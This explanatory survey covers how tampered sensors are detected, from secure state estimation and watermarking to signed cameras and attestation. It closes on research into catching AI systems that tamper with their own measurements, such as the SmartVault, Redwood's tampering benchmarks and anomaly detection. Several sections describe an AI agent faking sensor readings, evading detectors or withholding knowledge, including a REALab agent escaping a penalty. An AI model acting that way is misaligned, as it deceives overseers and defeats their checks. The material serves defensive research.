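The starting state can be worked out from T steps of readings, whichever q sensors the attacker controls, exactly when this holds for every z other than zero:

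|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2q

The vector z is the difference between two possible starting states, and supp picks out the sensors with a nonzero entry. The left side counts the sensors that would at some point give different readings for the two states. If there were only 2q such sensors, an attacker could falsify q of them to produce the same readings as if the system had started in the other state and the attacker had falsified the other q.

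Suppose a cart rolls along an aisle at a constant speed, and three sensors measure its position. Any two starting states that differ in position or speed give different readings on all three sensors within two steps. Since 3 is greater than 2 × 1, the system can tolerate one compromised sensor. Now suppose a speedometer replaces one of the position sensors. Two starting points a metre apart, at the same speed, give different readings on only two sensors, so the system can't tolerate even one compromised sensor. If the two position sensors disagree by a metre, the speedometer doesn't show which is right.

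No system can tolerate false readings from half or more of its sensors. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems can tolerate any number below half, given enough steps, although the cart with a speedometer is an exception. They also prove that a designer can often reach this maximum by changing how a trusted local controller responds to the state.

Working out the state can take a lot of computing power. The most reliable method finds the smallest set of compromised sensors that would explain the readings. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. With 20 sensors, there are about a million possible sets to check.

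Fawzi and colleagues therefore propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of sensors that have them. If the five thermometers read 4, 4, 4, 20 and 20, an estimate of 4 leaves a total discrepancy of 32 and an estimate of 20 leaves 48, so the method correctly chooses 4.

This shortcut can fail when the full search would succeed. Suppose three sensors measure a quantity whose true value is 1, but the first multiplies it by three, so the correct readings are 3, 1 and 1. If an attacker changes the 3 to 0, an estimate of 1 leaves a total discrepancy of 3, and an estimate of 0 leaves 2. The shortcut returns 0, even though that would require two false sensors instead of one.

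These results assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, which is reasonable if taking over a sensor takes much longer than making the estimate. They also assume that the model is accurate. This assumption is harder to meet, because errors in the model produce discrepancies even when every sensor is working.

### Adding a secret signal to the commands

Comparing sensors doesn't help if the attacker controls all of them. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) reports that the Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack and then replayed them in a loop. *TRUST Security Seminar*, CITRIS's summary of a talk on replay attacks, compares them to intruders replaying security video. A replay attacker doesn't need to know how the plant works, as long as the plant is supposed to be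 in a steady state.

In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli examined whether a standard alarm would detect a replay. The alarm uses residuals, which are the differences between the readings and a model's predictions of them. It adds up the squared residuals from the last N steps, after scaling them by their normal variation:

g_k = Σ r_tᵀ (CPCᵀ + R)⁻¹ r_t

Here r_t is the residual at step t, P is the uncertainty in the predicted state, and R is the sensor noise. With one sensor, each term is the squared residual divided by its normal variance. The alarm sounds when g_k exceeds a threshold.

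This is called a chi-squared detector. It often fails to detect a replay, because each recorded reading follows from the previous one just as it did originally. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues explain in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that, with some controllers, the chance of an alarm eventually falls to the ordinary false-alarm rate.

Mo and Sinopoli's remedy, physical watermarking, is to add a small random signal to the controller's commands and keep its values secret. A recording can then be distinguished from genuine readings because it contains the response to an old signal instead of the current one.

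Suppose a controller keeps the cold store near its target temperature. Let x be the number of degrees above the target, and suppose it changes as follows:

x[t+1] = 0.4 x[t] + u[t] + e[t] + w[t+1]

The disturbance w is random, with a variance of 1. The controller receives a reported temperature z and sets the command u to −0.4 × z. It then adds the secret signal e, which also has a variance of 1. The residual is:

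r[t+1] = z[t+1] − 0.4 z[t] − u[t] − e[t]

If the readings are genuine, only the disturbance remains, so the residual has a variance of 1. A recording contains an old disturbance w′ and an old signal e′, so the residual is w′ + e′ − e, which has a variance of 3.

Over ten steps, the detector's sum averages 10 in normal operation and 30 during a replay. With a threshold of 18.3, the detector raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects the replay 81% of the time. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) points out that the replay also makes the residual correlate with the secret signal, which gives the controller another way to detect it.

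The drawback is that the signal disturbs the temperature, doubling its variance from 1 to 2. A signal with a variance of 0.1 would raise it only to 1.1, but ten steps would then detect the replay just 12% of the time. For a system with one state and one command, *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* (2018) gives the extra cost as:

extra cost = (U + B² (W + L²U) / (1 − (A + BL)²)) × σ_e²

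W is the weight on temperature errors and U the weight on control effort. L is the controller's response to the temperature, B is the effect of a command, and σ_e² is the variance of the secret signal. In the cold store, A is 0.4, B is 1 and L is −0.4. If only temperature errors matter, so that W is 1 and U is 0, the extra cost is exactly σ_e².

The signals in published examples raise the control cost by a fairly large amount. Weerakkody and colleagues simulated a set of water tanks with a signal that raised it by 30%, and *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) used one that raised it by 40%.

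### What an undetected attacker can still do

An attacker who controls the thermometer and knows the controller's rule can simulate a cold store, with its own random disturbances, and report the simulated temperatures instead of replaying a recording. Without a secret signal, no test could distinguish these temperatures from those of a real cold store.

Satchidanandan and Kumar therefore check two long-run averages. One is the average of the squared residual, which should be 1 in this example. The other leaves the secret signal in, as the average of (z[t+1] − 0.4 z[t] − u[t])², and should be 2. Different kinds of false readings give different results:

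| Reported temperature | Signal subtracted (should be 1) | Signal left in (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine** | 1 | 2 |
| **Old recording** | 3 | 2 |
| **Simulation without the secret signal** | 2 | 1 |
| **Simulation with neither signal nor disturbances** | 1 | 0 |
| **Simulation that includes the secret signal** | 1 | 2 |

Neither average is enough alone, because the recording passes one test and the simulation without disturbances passes the other. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that readings can pass both tests only if:

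lim (1/T) Σ v[k]² = 0

Here v is what the attacker's false readings add to the residual, and the average is over T steps as T goes to infinity. In a stable system, the average squared difference between the reported and true temperatures is then also zero. Under suitable conditions, the guarantee extends to systems with many sensors, even if the attacker controls all of them.

However, the guarantee covers only averages over infinite time. A false reading that lasts ten minutes adds nothing to such an average, even if ten minutes is long enough to spoil the food. Real tests use a limited number of readings, so they can raise false alarms and take time to detect an attack. The proof also requires an accurate model and actuators that carry out the controller's commands correctly.

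An attacker who can also tamper with the actuators can avoid detection. Suppose they warm the cold store by 10 degrees and subtract 10 degrees from each genuine reading. The readings still respond to the secret signal, and the residuals look normal. Weerakkody and colleagues propose adding an extra physical system whose behaviour changes at random, on a schedule known only to the defender. The attacker would then have to hide the effect of their tampering on that system's readings without knowing how it currently behaves. In a simulation, an attacker who knew the schedule stayed hidden, but one who knew only its statistics was easy to detect.

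A secret signal can also help distinguish faults from attacks. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017) simulated a sensor fault that set off the chi-squared detector but not a second detector, which checked whether the readings matched the secret signal. For example, a thermometer that suddenly read three degrees too high would still respond to the signal. But a thermometer stuck at one value would be hard to tell from a replay, because its readings would not respond to the signal.

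### Tests on a motor and a robot arm

*DynaMark* (2025) tested the method on a physical stepper motor. It used reinforcement learning to adjust the strength of the secret signal. When the researchers began replaying old position readings, the motor's real position moved away from the reported one, and the detector's estimated probability of an attack reached 1 within five samples. A simpler way of setting the strength appeared to make the signal too weak to detect replays reliably.

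Camera images are harder to check because nobody has a simple equation for how each pixel should change. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a neural network that compresses each image to 64 numbers. A second network predicts how those numbers will change over the next four frames, given the commands and the secret signal. Together, the two networks act as a forward model for images.

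They tested it in a simulation of a robot arm that had to reach a target while avoiding a person's moving arm. The replayed images came from a run that had started in the same state, so they looked right at first. With the secret signal, the detector raised an alarm only after the replay began in 29 of 30 runs, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. In the other run, it also raised an alarm before the replay. Without the signal, it detected none of the replays.

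The detector also raised an alarm in 6 of 30 runs without an attack, so most of its alarms would be false if attacks were rare. False alarms matter less if the response is harmless, and here a separate supervisor stopped the robot's arm. Without the supervisor, the robot came within 3 cm of the person's arm in 20 of 30 replay runs. With the supervisor, it never got that close, although two of the 30 stops happened before the attack.

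*A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) uses the same principle to work out which car in a camera's view belongs to a given communication address, by testing whether the observed motion fits the car's control inputs.

### When the agent is the tamperer

These tests assume that the tamperer doesn't know the secret signal. If the robot generates the signal itself, it can report simulated readings that respond correctly to it. In the cold store, the simulation that includes the secret signal passes both tests whatever the real temperature is.

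Something other than the robot would therefore have to hold the secret. A separate device could receive the robot's commands, add the signal to them before they reach the motors, and check the readings. Like the attacker in Satchidanandan and Kumar's proof, the robot might then know its own command and the true temperature, but it would observe only the combined effect of the signal and the disturbance. The guarantee should carry over as long as the robot cannot read or bypass the device.

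Parameshwaran and colleagues already use a similar arrangement, although they designed it to stop outsiders. They add the signal outside the arm's controller, and their supervisor can override the controller's commands. But the controller also receives the arm's joint positions. If the controller were the tamperer, it might work out the signal from those positions and generate matching images. To prevent this, the designer would have to withhold the joint positions or require each image before the controller had time to fake it.

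Even if the secret is well kept, the test shows only that the readings respond to the robot's movements. If the robot taped a photograph over its lens, the picture would stay the same as the robot moved, and the test would detect it. But if the robot propped up a photograph of a parcel on the shelf, the photograph would shift in the picture much as a real parcel would, and the test would miss it. A scale under the shelf could reveal the trick, unless the robot also put something heavy behind the photograph.

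## Authenticating sensors with cryptography and tamper-evident hardware

A secret test signal can show that pictures respond to the robot's movements, but an agent that knows the signal can fake the response. The camera can instead sign each picture with a secret key that nothing else holds. The robot's program can then check that a picture came from that camera and that nobody has changed it since.

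### From the lens to the robot's program

Suppose the warehouse gives the delivery robot a camera that signs its pictures. Each link between the lens and the counting program needs its own protection:

| Link | What protects it | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensing element** | A sealed housing around the sensor and its wiring | Anything in front of the lens |
| **Signing key** | A chip that signs data without releasing the key | Physical attacks on the chip, and tricks that make it sign other data |
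| **Firmware (the camera's built-in software)** | Secure boot, which blocks unapproved software, and attestation | Flaws in the approved software |
| **Transport** | The signature, and a number that shows the picture is new | Delays and blocked messages |
| **Storage** | The signature, and a hash-chained log that reveals missing entries | Loss of the whole archive |

When a picture arrives, the counting program has to check its signature and reject the picture if the check fails. If the robot can edit that program, it can remove the check and make the other protections useless.

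### How a signature works

The camera has two related keys. It signs a hash of the picture with the private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

In RSA, a widely used signature scheme, the rest is arithmetic with remainders. Suppose the hash is 4, the private key is 7, and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. If "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33, then:

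signature = 4⁷ mod 33 = 16

check = 16³ mod 33 = 4

The check returns the hash of the original picture, which is 4. If an intruder adds a parcel to the picture and the picture's hash becomes 5, the two hashes don't match, so the program rejects the picture. The program would also reject a picture damaged by a faulty cable, and it couldn't distinguish this damage from tampering. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, so real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

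The program must also check which camera a public key belongs to. The manufacturer therefore issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a particular camera. The manufacturer can revoke the certificate if it should no longer be trusted.

### Rejecting old pictures

A thief could replay an old signed picture of a full shelf, and its signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the program can send the camera an unpredictable number, called a nonce, which the camera signs together with the picture. An old picture would then be signed with the wrong number. The nonce has to be long. If it had only four digits, a thief with 500 recorded pictures would have about a 5% chance of holding one that matched.

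*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes two alternatives to having a program send each device a separate nonce. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published it as RFC 9334, an informational document and not a standard. It deals with reports about a device's software, but the same methods work for pictures. The device can sign the current time, if it has a trustworthy clock. Or a central server can regularly send a new number to every device and program at once. With the second method, an attacker who delays the server's messages can make a program accept old data as new.

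A nonce proves only that the camera signed the picture after receiving the nonce. The camera could have taken the picture much earlier, so its firmware has to take a new picture for each nonce.

### Secure boot and attestation

Altered firmware could make the camera sign any picture. With secure boot, the camera checks the signature on each piece of software before running it, and stops if the signature is wrong. The robot's program cannot observe these checks from outside the camera, so it also needs attestation, a signed statement from the camera about its identity and the software it is running.

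Birkholz and colleagues describe a device that starts up in layers. In the warehouse, this would work as follows:

1. The camera first runs code from read-only memory. This code calculates a hash of the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system, and records it where the bootloader cannot change it.
2. The bootloader calculates and records a hash of the operating system's core before starting it.
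3. The camera signs the hashes together with a nonce and sends them to a verifier, which could be a server in the warehouse office.
4. The verifier compares the hashes with the values the manufacturer has published for approved software.
5. The verifier sends its verdict to the counting program, which decides whether to accept the camera's pictures.

Nothing measures the read-only code, so the manufacturer has to vouch for it. The software being measured must have no access to the attestation key, or it could forge its own report. A separate chip can isolate the key, but Birkholz and colleagues note that in a very simple device, such as a Bluetooth speaker, the only real barrier may be a sturdy housing.

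The software may change right after the camera sends the report, making the report outdated. Matching hashes also show only that the software is the approved version, so if that version has a flaw, every camera running it still passes.

### Cameras that sign photographs

Nikon had a flaw of this kind in 2025. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for signed records of an image's origin and edits. On 27 August, Nikon (2025) released firmware that added C2PA signatures to its Z6III camera, and announced that users could prove that a photo came from a Nikon camera.

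Nikon confirmed a problem eight days later. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how the photographer Adam Horshack converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane to Nikon's own file format, then used the camera's multiple-exposure mode to get it signed. The signature was valid, but the image data never passed through the certified camera's sensor. Attestation would not have revealed the problem, because the camera was running Nikon's official firmware.

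Nikon suspended the service and then revoked every certificate it had issued, so photographers could no longer use the signatures on their genuine pictures as proof. The revocation didn't stop forgeries completely, because cameras that stayed disconnected from Nikon's servers could go on signing and the available checking tools didn't check for revocation by default. When users switched that check on, Horshack's pictures failed. According to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026), the service was still disabled almost a year later. C2PA isn't in the list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026).

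Other manufacturers have continued with the standard. Canon scheduled its own system for May 2026, with timestamps from outside authorities. These prove that a picture existed by a certain time, but the time of capture still comes from the camera's internal clock, which Canon doesn't guarantee is right.

### Satellite navigation signals

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from data broadcast by several satellites and the time each signal takes to arrive. In spoofing, an attacker transmits false signals to mislead the receiver. According to the European Commission (2025), a growing number of users, including some in civil aviation, experience position errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, often without realising it.

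Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, began authenticating its navigation data for all users on 24 July 2025, through a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Satellites can't answer a nonce from every receiver, so OSNMA relies on a delay. A satellite broadcasts a short code, calculated from the data with a secret key, and reveals the key shortly afterwards. The receiver checks that the key belongs to Galileo, then uses it to recalculate the code and compares the result with the broadcast one. A forger learns the key too late to use it, as long as the receiver's clock is roughly right. A receiver whose clock is far behind might accept data forged after the key was revealed.

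The code doesn't protect the signal's arrival time. An attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with different delays. A delay of one microsecond makes a satellite seem about 300 metres further away, even though its data still passes the check. A second service will help authenticate these distance measurements, and the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* describes it as close to launch. OSNMA also doesn't protect against jamming, as GeoConnexion points out, so an attacker can still leave a receiver with no position.

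The protection works only in receivers that perform the check. By July 2026, manufacturers worldwide were building the check into commercial products, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026).

### Sealed cameras in nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its cameras are in plants run by the people it is checking, so anyone there who wanted to tamper with them would have physical access, just as a robot has to its own camera. About a decade ago, it had more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world and over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities.

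The cameras sign images close to the sensor, inside a sealed enclosure, so an intruder has little chance to replace an image before the camera signs it. They have three layers of cryptographic protection, and long-lasting batteries keep them running if the power fails or someone cuts it.

A tamper-evident enclosure shows permanent signs that somebody has opened it, such as a broken seal. It doesn't stop the intruder and is useful only if someone inspects it later. A tamper-responding enclosure detects the intrusion and reacts at once, for example by erasing the signing key. The intruder can then still use the camera but can't sign its pictures. However, a hard knock or a faulty detector can also erase the key, and someone who only wants to disable the camera can trigger the response deliberately.

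These cameras stay in use for many years while attackers' tools improve. Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi (2016), in *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System*, report that the IAEA first installed this generation in 2010 and expected to need new cameras from 2025. They wanted the next generation to last at least ten years.

### Physical attacks on trusted processors

Many computers keep their keys in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that protects data even from the computer's operating system. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on these environments in server processors: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker connects a small device between the processor and its memory.

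Intel acknowledges that the first two attacks can expose the keys its processors use for attestation. TEE.fail extended the method to newer memory, and SecurityWeek reports that it can also expose keys that undermine the protection on Nvidia's graphics processors. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, WireTap required less than 45 minutes and less than $1,000 of hardware. WireTap's developers used a forged attestation to join a blockchain company's test network and obtain a secret from it.

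Someone with a stolen attestation key can make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one. A remote verifier cannot detect this, because the signature is valid.

Chipmakers and their critics disagree about whether this counts as a failure. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because its protection doesn't cover physical attacks. The security expert Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that trusted execution environments are supposed to withstand physical attacks. AMD's position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but less so for a robot that someone could steal.

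WireTap recommends restricting who can run trusted machines. Birkholz and colleagues similarly note that an owner may choose to trust only specific devices kept in a secure place, because someone who has a device can attack it in many ways.

### A true picture of a photograph

Suppose every link works, and a thief holds a photograph of a full shelf in front of the robot's lens. The camera is genuine and runs approved software. It takes a new picture, adds the nonce and signs both. Every check passes, because the picture is an accurate image of the photograph. The signature shows which device produced the data and that the data has not changed, but not what is on the shelf.

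Some cameras address this by measuring depth. According to Sony (2025), its system records three-dimensional information along with the signature at the moment of capture. This can distinguish a real object from a flat image on a screen, although one of the supported camcorders lacks the feature, according to PetaPixel's *Sony's Camera Verify Website Now Supports Authenticated Video Sharing* (2026). Sony opened its verification service to individual photographers on 2 December 2026. The service doesn't guarantee that what a photo shows is true, according to Mynavi News' *ソニー、写真が実際にカメラで撮影されたことを証明する「Camera Verify」。個人でも利用可能に* (2026). In the warehouse, for example, an empty box would still pass the depth test.

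A scale under the shelf would help detect the empty box, and if the scale signed its readings too, an intruder on the network couldn't alter them. A camera on the ceiling is harder to reach than one on the robot, and if its view includes the aisle, it can record someone setting up a photograph. The manager can also control the surroundings, for instance by locking the aisle at night.

Fewer of these measures work if the robot is the tamperer and can touch the camera. The robot can cover the lens or point the camera elsewhere, however well the camera protects its key. Signatures and nonces still prevent the robot from substituting an old or invented picture, but only if it can't extract the key and a computer outside its control sends the nonces and checks the signatures. Attestation depends on both conditions too. A tamper-responding enclosure makes the key harder to extract. A tamper-evident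 seal works only if a person inspects it and the robot can't replace it with a convincing copy.

A ceiling camera beyond the robot's reach avoids most of these problems, but the robot still has to work at the shelf, where it could leave a substitute box of the right size and weight. The camera and the scale would report that box correctly. To detect the substitution, someone would have to open a few parcels at times the robot couldn't predict.

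## Training models to reveal when measurements have been tampered with

A program that plans to leave a substitute box on the shelf probably contains information about the substitution. If the manager could get the program to report that information, people would have to open fewer parcels.

### A predictor and a reporter

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe this problem using an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI operates its doors and other devices, and chooses what to do in three steps:

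1. A predictor takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. A second model, trained on people's judgments, rates how good the predicted video looks.
3. The AI carries out the sequence with the highest rating.

Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. The highest-rated one might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond, the predictor has to account for the picture, so it must represent the tampering somewhere, but it outputs only the video. Eliciting latent knowledge means training a model to report such hidden information.

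An obvious approach is to add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train it on simple situations where they are sure of the answer, and hope it stays honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator instead works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

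| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| **The diamond is plainly there** | Yes | Yes |
| **A thief takes it in full view** | No | No |
| **Someone tampers clumsily with the camera** | No | No |
| **Someone tampers in a way no person would notice** | No | Yes |

People can supply reliable answers only for the first three situations, where the reporters agree. Belief-based rewards also need a reliable reading of an agent's beliefs, which a direct translator would provide.

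### Why correct answers may not be enough

Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse, because training then favours the human simulator over the direct translator. If tampering fools the people giving the answers in 5 of 1,000 training examples, the simulator matches all 1,000 of their answers and the translator matches only 995.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use causal influence diagrams to prove two versions of this argument for agents that choose the best policy however the environment shifts. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every such agent ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, a training method that is indifferent between such agents may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

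The second theorem establishes only a risk, and it doesn't cover methods that prefer one reporter for reasons other than its answers. It might not apply to a method that examined the model's internal calculations, for example. The proofs also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which makes the problem easier than it may be in practice.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use the simulator. It trains the model under oversight of varying quality, telling it how good the oversight is, and in use asks for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. Simulating an evaluator who could not be fooled would give the same answers as direct translation. But no training example comes from such an evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate, and could do so in more than one way.

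### Three sensors that all read "good"

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) at the nonprofit Redwood Research study the narrower problem of measurement tampering, which means making sensors report a good outcome that has not occurred. They argue that tampering may be easier to detect than other hidden knowledge because failed attempts can leave evidence. If an AI fakes the video from only one of two cameras, the two videos disagree, whereas a failure without tampering usually makes both look bad.

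Suppose a camera, a scale and a radio-tag reader check the delivery robot's shelf, and a model predicts their readings from the robot's plan. The model has four internal values, each 0 or 1. P is 1 if a parcel will be on the shelf. C, S and R are 1 if something other than a parcel will make the camera, scale and reader, respectively, give a good reading. The model predicts "good" for a sensor if P or that sensor's value is 1.

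| Plan | P | C | S | R | Camera, scale, reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deliver the parcel** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Good, good, good |
| **Do nothing** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Bad, bad, bad |
| **Tape up a photograph and put a brick on the scale** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Good, good, bad |
| **Do both and add a loose radio tag** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Good, good, good |

The readings for the first and last plans are identical, but the model arrives at them differently. A designer who doesn't know what the four values mean can still train a probe on them, by labelling the two simple plans "no tampering" and the plan with mixed readings "tampering". A probe that scores C + S + R fits these labels, with scores of 0, 0 and 2. It gives the last plan a score of 3, although its training data included no examples of successful tampering.

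This method depends on what causes the disagreement. If scales often break by accident, many plans with mixed readings will involve no tampering, and the probe may learn to detect broken scales. Roger and colleagues also point out that the method can't tell whether an AI protected its sensors from an outside attacker or the attack succeeded, since both cases involve signs of attempted tampering.

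### The 2023 benchmark

A real model has thousands of internal values, and nobody knows in advance whether any correspond to P or C. Roger and colleagues therefore built four sets of text examples to test detectors on language models:

| Dataset | Intended outcome | Measurements | How they can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diamond in a vault** | A short program leaves a diamond object in a list | The list's greatest shine and hardness, and whether its printed contents include "Diamond" | The program adds decoys or rewrites the printing code |
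| **Generated stories** | An AI in a story earns a target profit | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transactions | The AI forges the evidence |
| **Text properties** | A text meets the last condition on a list, which triggers three changes to it | Whether the revised text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Other conditions trigger similar changes |
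| **Function correctness** | A program is correct | The results of its test cases | A wrong program passes them all |

Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and a harder untrusted part, where they sometimes don't. In the diamond dataset, the 5,000 trusted programs use only actions that cannot make every measurement falsely positive. Of the 20,000 untrusted programs, 40% are real positives, where every measurement is positive and the diamond is there, and 10% are fake positives, where every measurement is positive but the diamond is gone. The measurements disagree in 15% and are all negative in the rest.

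The researchers first trained a model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector without telling it the truth about any untrusted example. The simple baselines trained the model, or just a probe, on the trusted examples, or trained the model on all the measurements as if they were true. Four other techniques were more elaborate:

- Probing for evidence of tampering trains a probe to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree, as in the warehouse example.
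- Dirtiness probing trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that fake positives look stranger than real ones.
- Probing after concept erasure removes the direction in the model's activations that indicates whether all measurements are good. It then trains a probe on the trusted examples, in the hope that the remaining information reflects the truth.
- Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the model's overall verdict without the untrusted examples in which every measurement is good. The model then has less reason to base that verdict on signs of tampering.

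The score is again the area under the curve, this time for ranking real positives above fake ones, so random guessing scores 0.5. To estimate an upper bound, the researchers also trained detectors on the ground truth.

On the diamonds, all four techniques beat the simple baselines. The paper's account of the results says that none came close to the ceiling, but its summary table and discussion say that they nearly matched it. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best but stayed well below a nearly perfect ceiling, and some baselines ranked fake positives above real ones. The same probe beat the baselines on text properties but again fell well short of the ceiling. On function correctness, no technique beat the baselines, and the model was poor even at predicting the test results.

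Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) reran two of the 2023 tests in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, using the same model for the diamonds and a slightly smaller one for the stories. Probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories, compared with 0.95 and 0.86 originally. They suspect the difference comes from random variation in training the predictor and caution against comparing the figures directly, so the higher scores don't show that the technique improved.

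Roger and colleagues considered their datasets unrealistic in several ways. The diamond programs came from hand-written templates, and GPT-4 generated both the auditor's findings and the truth in the stories. The function dataset is closest to a problem developers already face, but it shows the model the test cases in advance. In that dataset and the text properties dataset, failed tampering leaves no strong evidence, because honest mistakes or chance can also make measurements disagree. Most importantly, no agent was trying to evade the detectors.

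A capable chatbot could solve some of these datasets if asked for the truth. Roger and colleagues didn't rely on this because they wanted to prepare for cases where people couldn't work out the answer themselves. In those cases, a model trained on human writing might answer with what people would believe, and current models' reports about their own internal states are too unreliable to rule that out.

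### Abnormal mechanisms and probes for truth

Mechanistic anomaly detection records a model's internal activity on trusted examples and flags new cases where that activity is unusual, even if the output looks normal. It doesn't need examples of failed tampering. In the warehouse example, C, S and R are 0 in both trusted plans, so the method would flag a new plan in which any of them is 1. It might also flag a harmless plan of an unfamiliar kind.

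Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on models that they had trained to answer in two ways. If a prompt contained one of 16 names like "Alice", the model was to answer correctly, and if it contained one of 16 names like "Bob", it was to use a faulty rule. The detectors learned from easy Alice questions and then had to recognise Bob's among harder ones. One used the Mahalanobis distance:

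d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of activations, μ is its average over the trusted examples, and Σ describes how the activations normally vary together. For a single activation with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 has a distance of 3.

On arithmetic, the best detectors scored at least 0.97 for both models tested, but results on other tasks were mixed. With Llama 3.1 8B, the best score was 0.74 on judging the sentiment of text and 0.58 on city populations, although the model had learned to answer differently for Bob on both tasks. No detector worked on every task and model.

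A probe for truth is an attempt to build the direct translator from a model's activations. According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), most studies agree that models represent truth along a straight line in their activations, and the paper's probes carried over reasonably well to new material after limited training. But Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) that the usual tests are too easy. They built datasets where some other feature stood out more than truth, where true and false examples were unbalanced, or where some questions had no well-defined answer. No technique they tested for eliciting truth was reliable on any of the three, and combining techniques helped only partly. A warehouse could easily have the first two problems, because what the manager would believe may stand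 out more than what is on the shelf, and the shelf is usually full.

Deliberate concealment is even harder to overcome. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model trained to withhold what it can work out about security flaws in code. The model resisted every elicitation method the researchers tested, although its written reasoning contained evidence of the answers it withheld.

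### Detectors that learn the easy cases

A probe trained on failed tampering may recognise only the kinds of tampering that sometimes fail. Suppose the robot takes over the cable that carries all three sensors' readings, so that the readings never disagree. The model might represent this takeover with a fifth value that is 0 in every training example. Nothing in training would lead the probe to give that value any weight, so it would score the takeover as 0, the same as an honest delivery.

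Roger and colleagues partly answered this by testing the diamond detectors on programs built from actions they had left out of training. The scores were similar, which is encouraging, but the same people wrote both sets of actions, so the new tricks may have resembled the old ones.

Daniels and colleagues propose a method, ACE, that works even when the sensors agree. It trains two classifiers to agree on the trusted examples but disagree confidently on some of the untrusted ones. Ideally, one learns whether the parcel is there and the other learns whether the sensors read "good". Successful tampering produces good readings without a parcel, so when the classifiers disagree, the designer trusts the one that outputs "no". ACE came within 0.01 of the best score on the diamonds without using any untrusted measurements. However, the classifiers can learn to disagree about something irrelevant,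 and the designer has to estimate how often they should disagree.

A detector can also succeed by using a clue unrelated to tampering. In an earlier version of the Alice and Bob test, each character had only one name, so a detector could do well by noticing that "Alice" was missing. Adding more names lowered the scores on most tasks.

### Training against a detector

Using a detector to lower an agent's reward is riskier than using it to raise an alarm, because the agent can then get more reward by fooling the detector. In the REALab experiment, for example, the agent escaped a penalty for tampering by moving the blocks a little at a time. An agent might also change how it represents tampering so that a probe no longer detects it.

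In the comments on *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a post from Redwood Research, researchers debated whether a fixed tampering detector would be enough when training an agent. One objected that training would push the agent towards plans that have most of the benefits of tampering but fall outside the detector's definition, and would discourage it from developing a clear internal distinction between tampering and not tampering. The reply was that tampering and honest work earn high ratings for very different reasons, so a fixed detector might be enough if that difference is clear inside the model. Neither side had experimental evidence.

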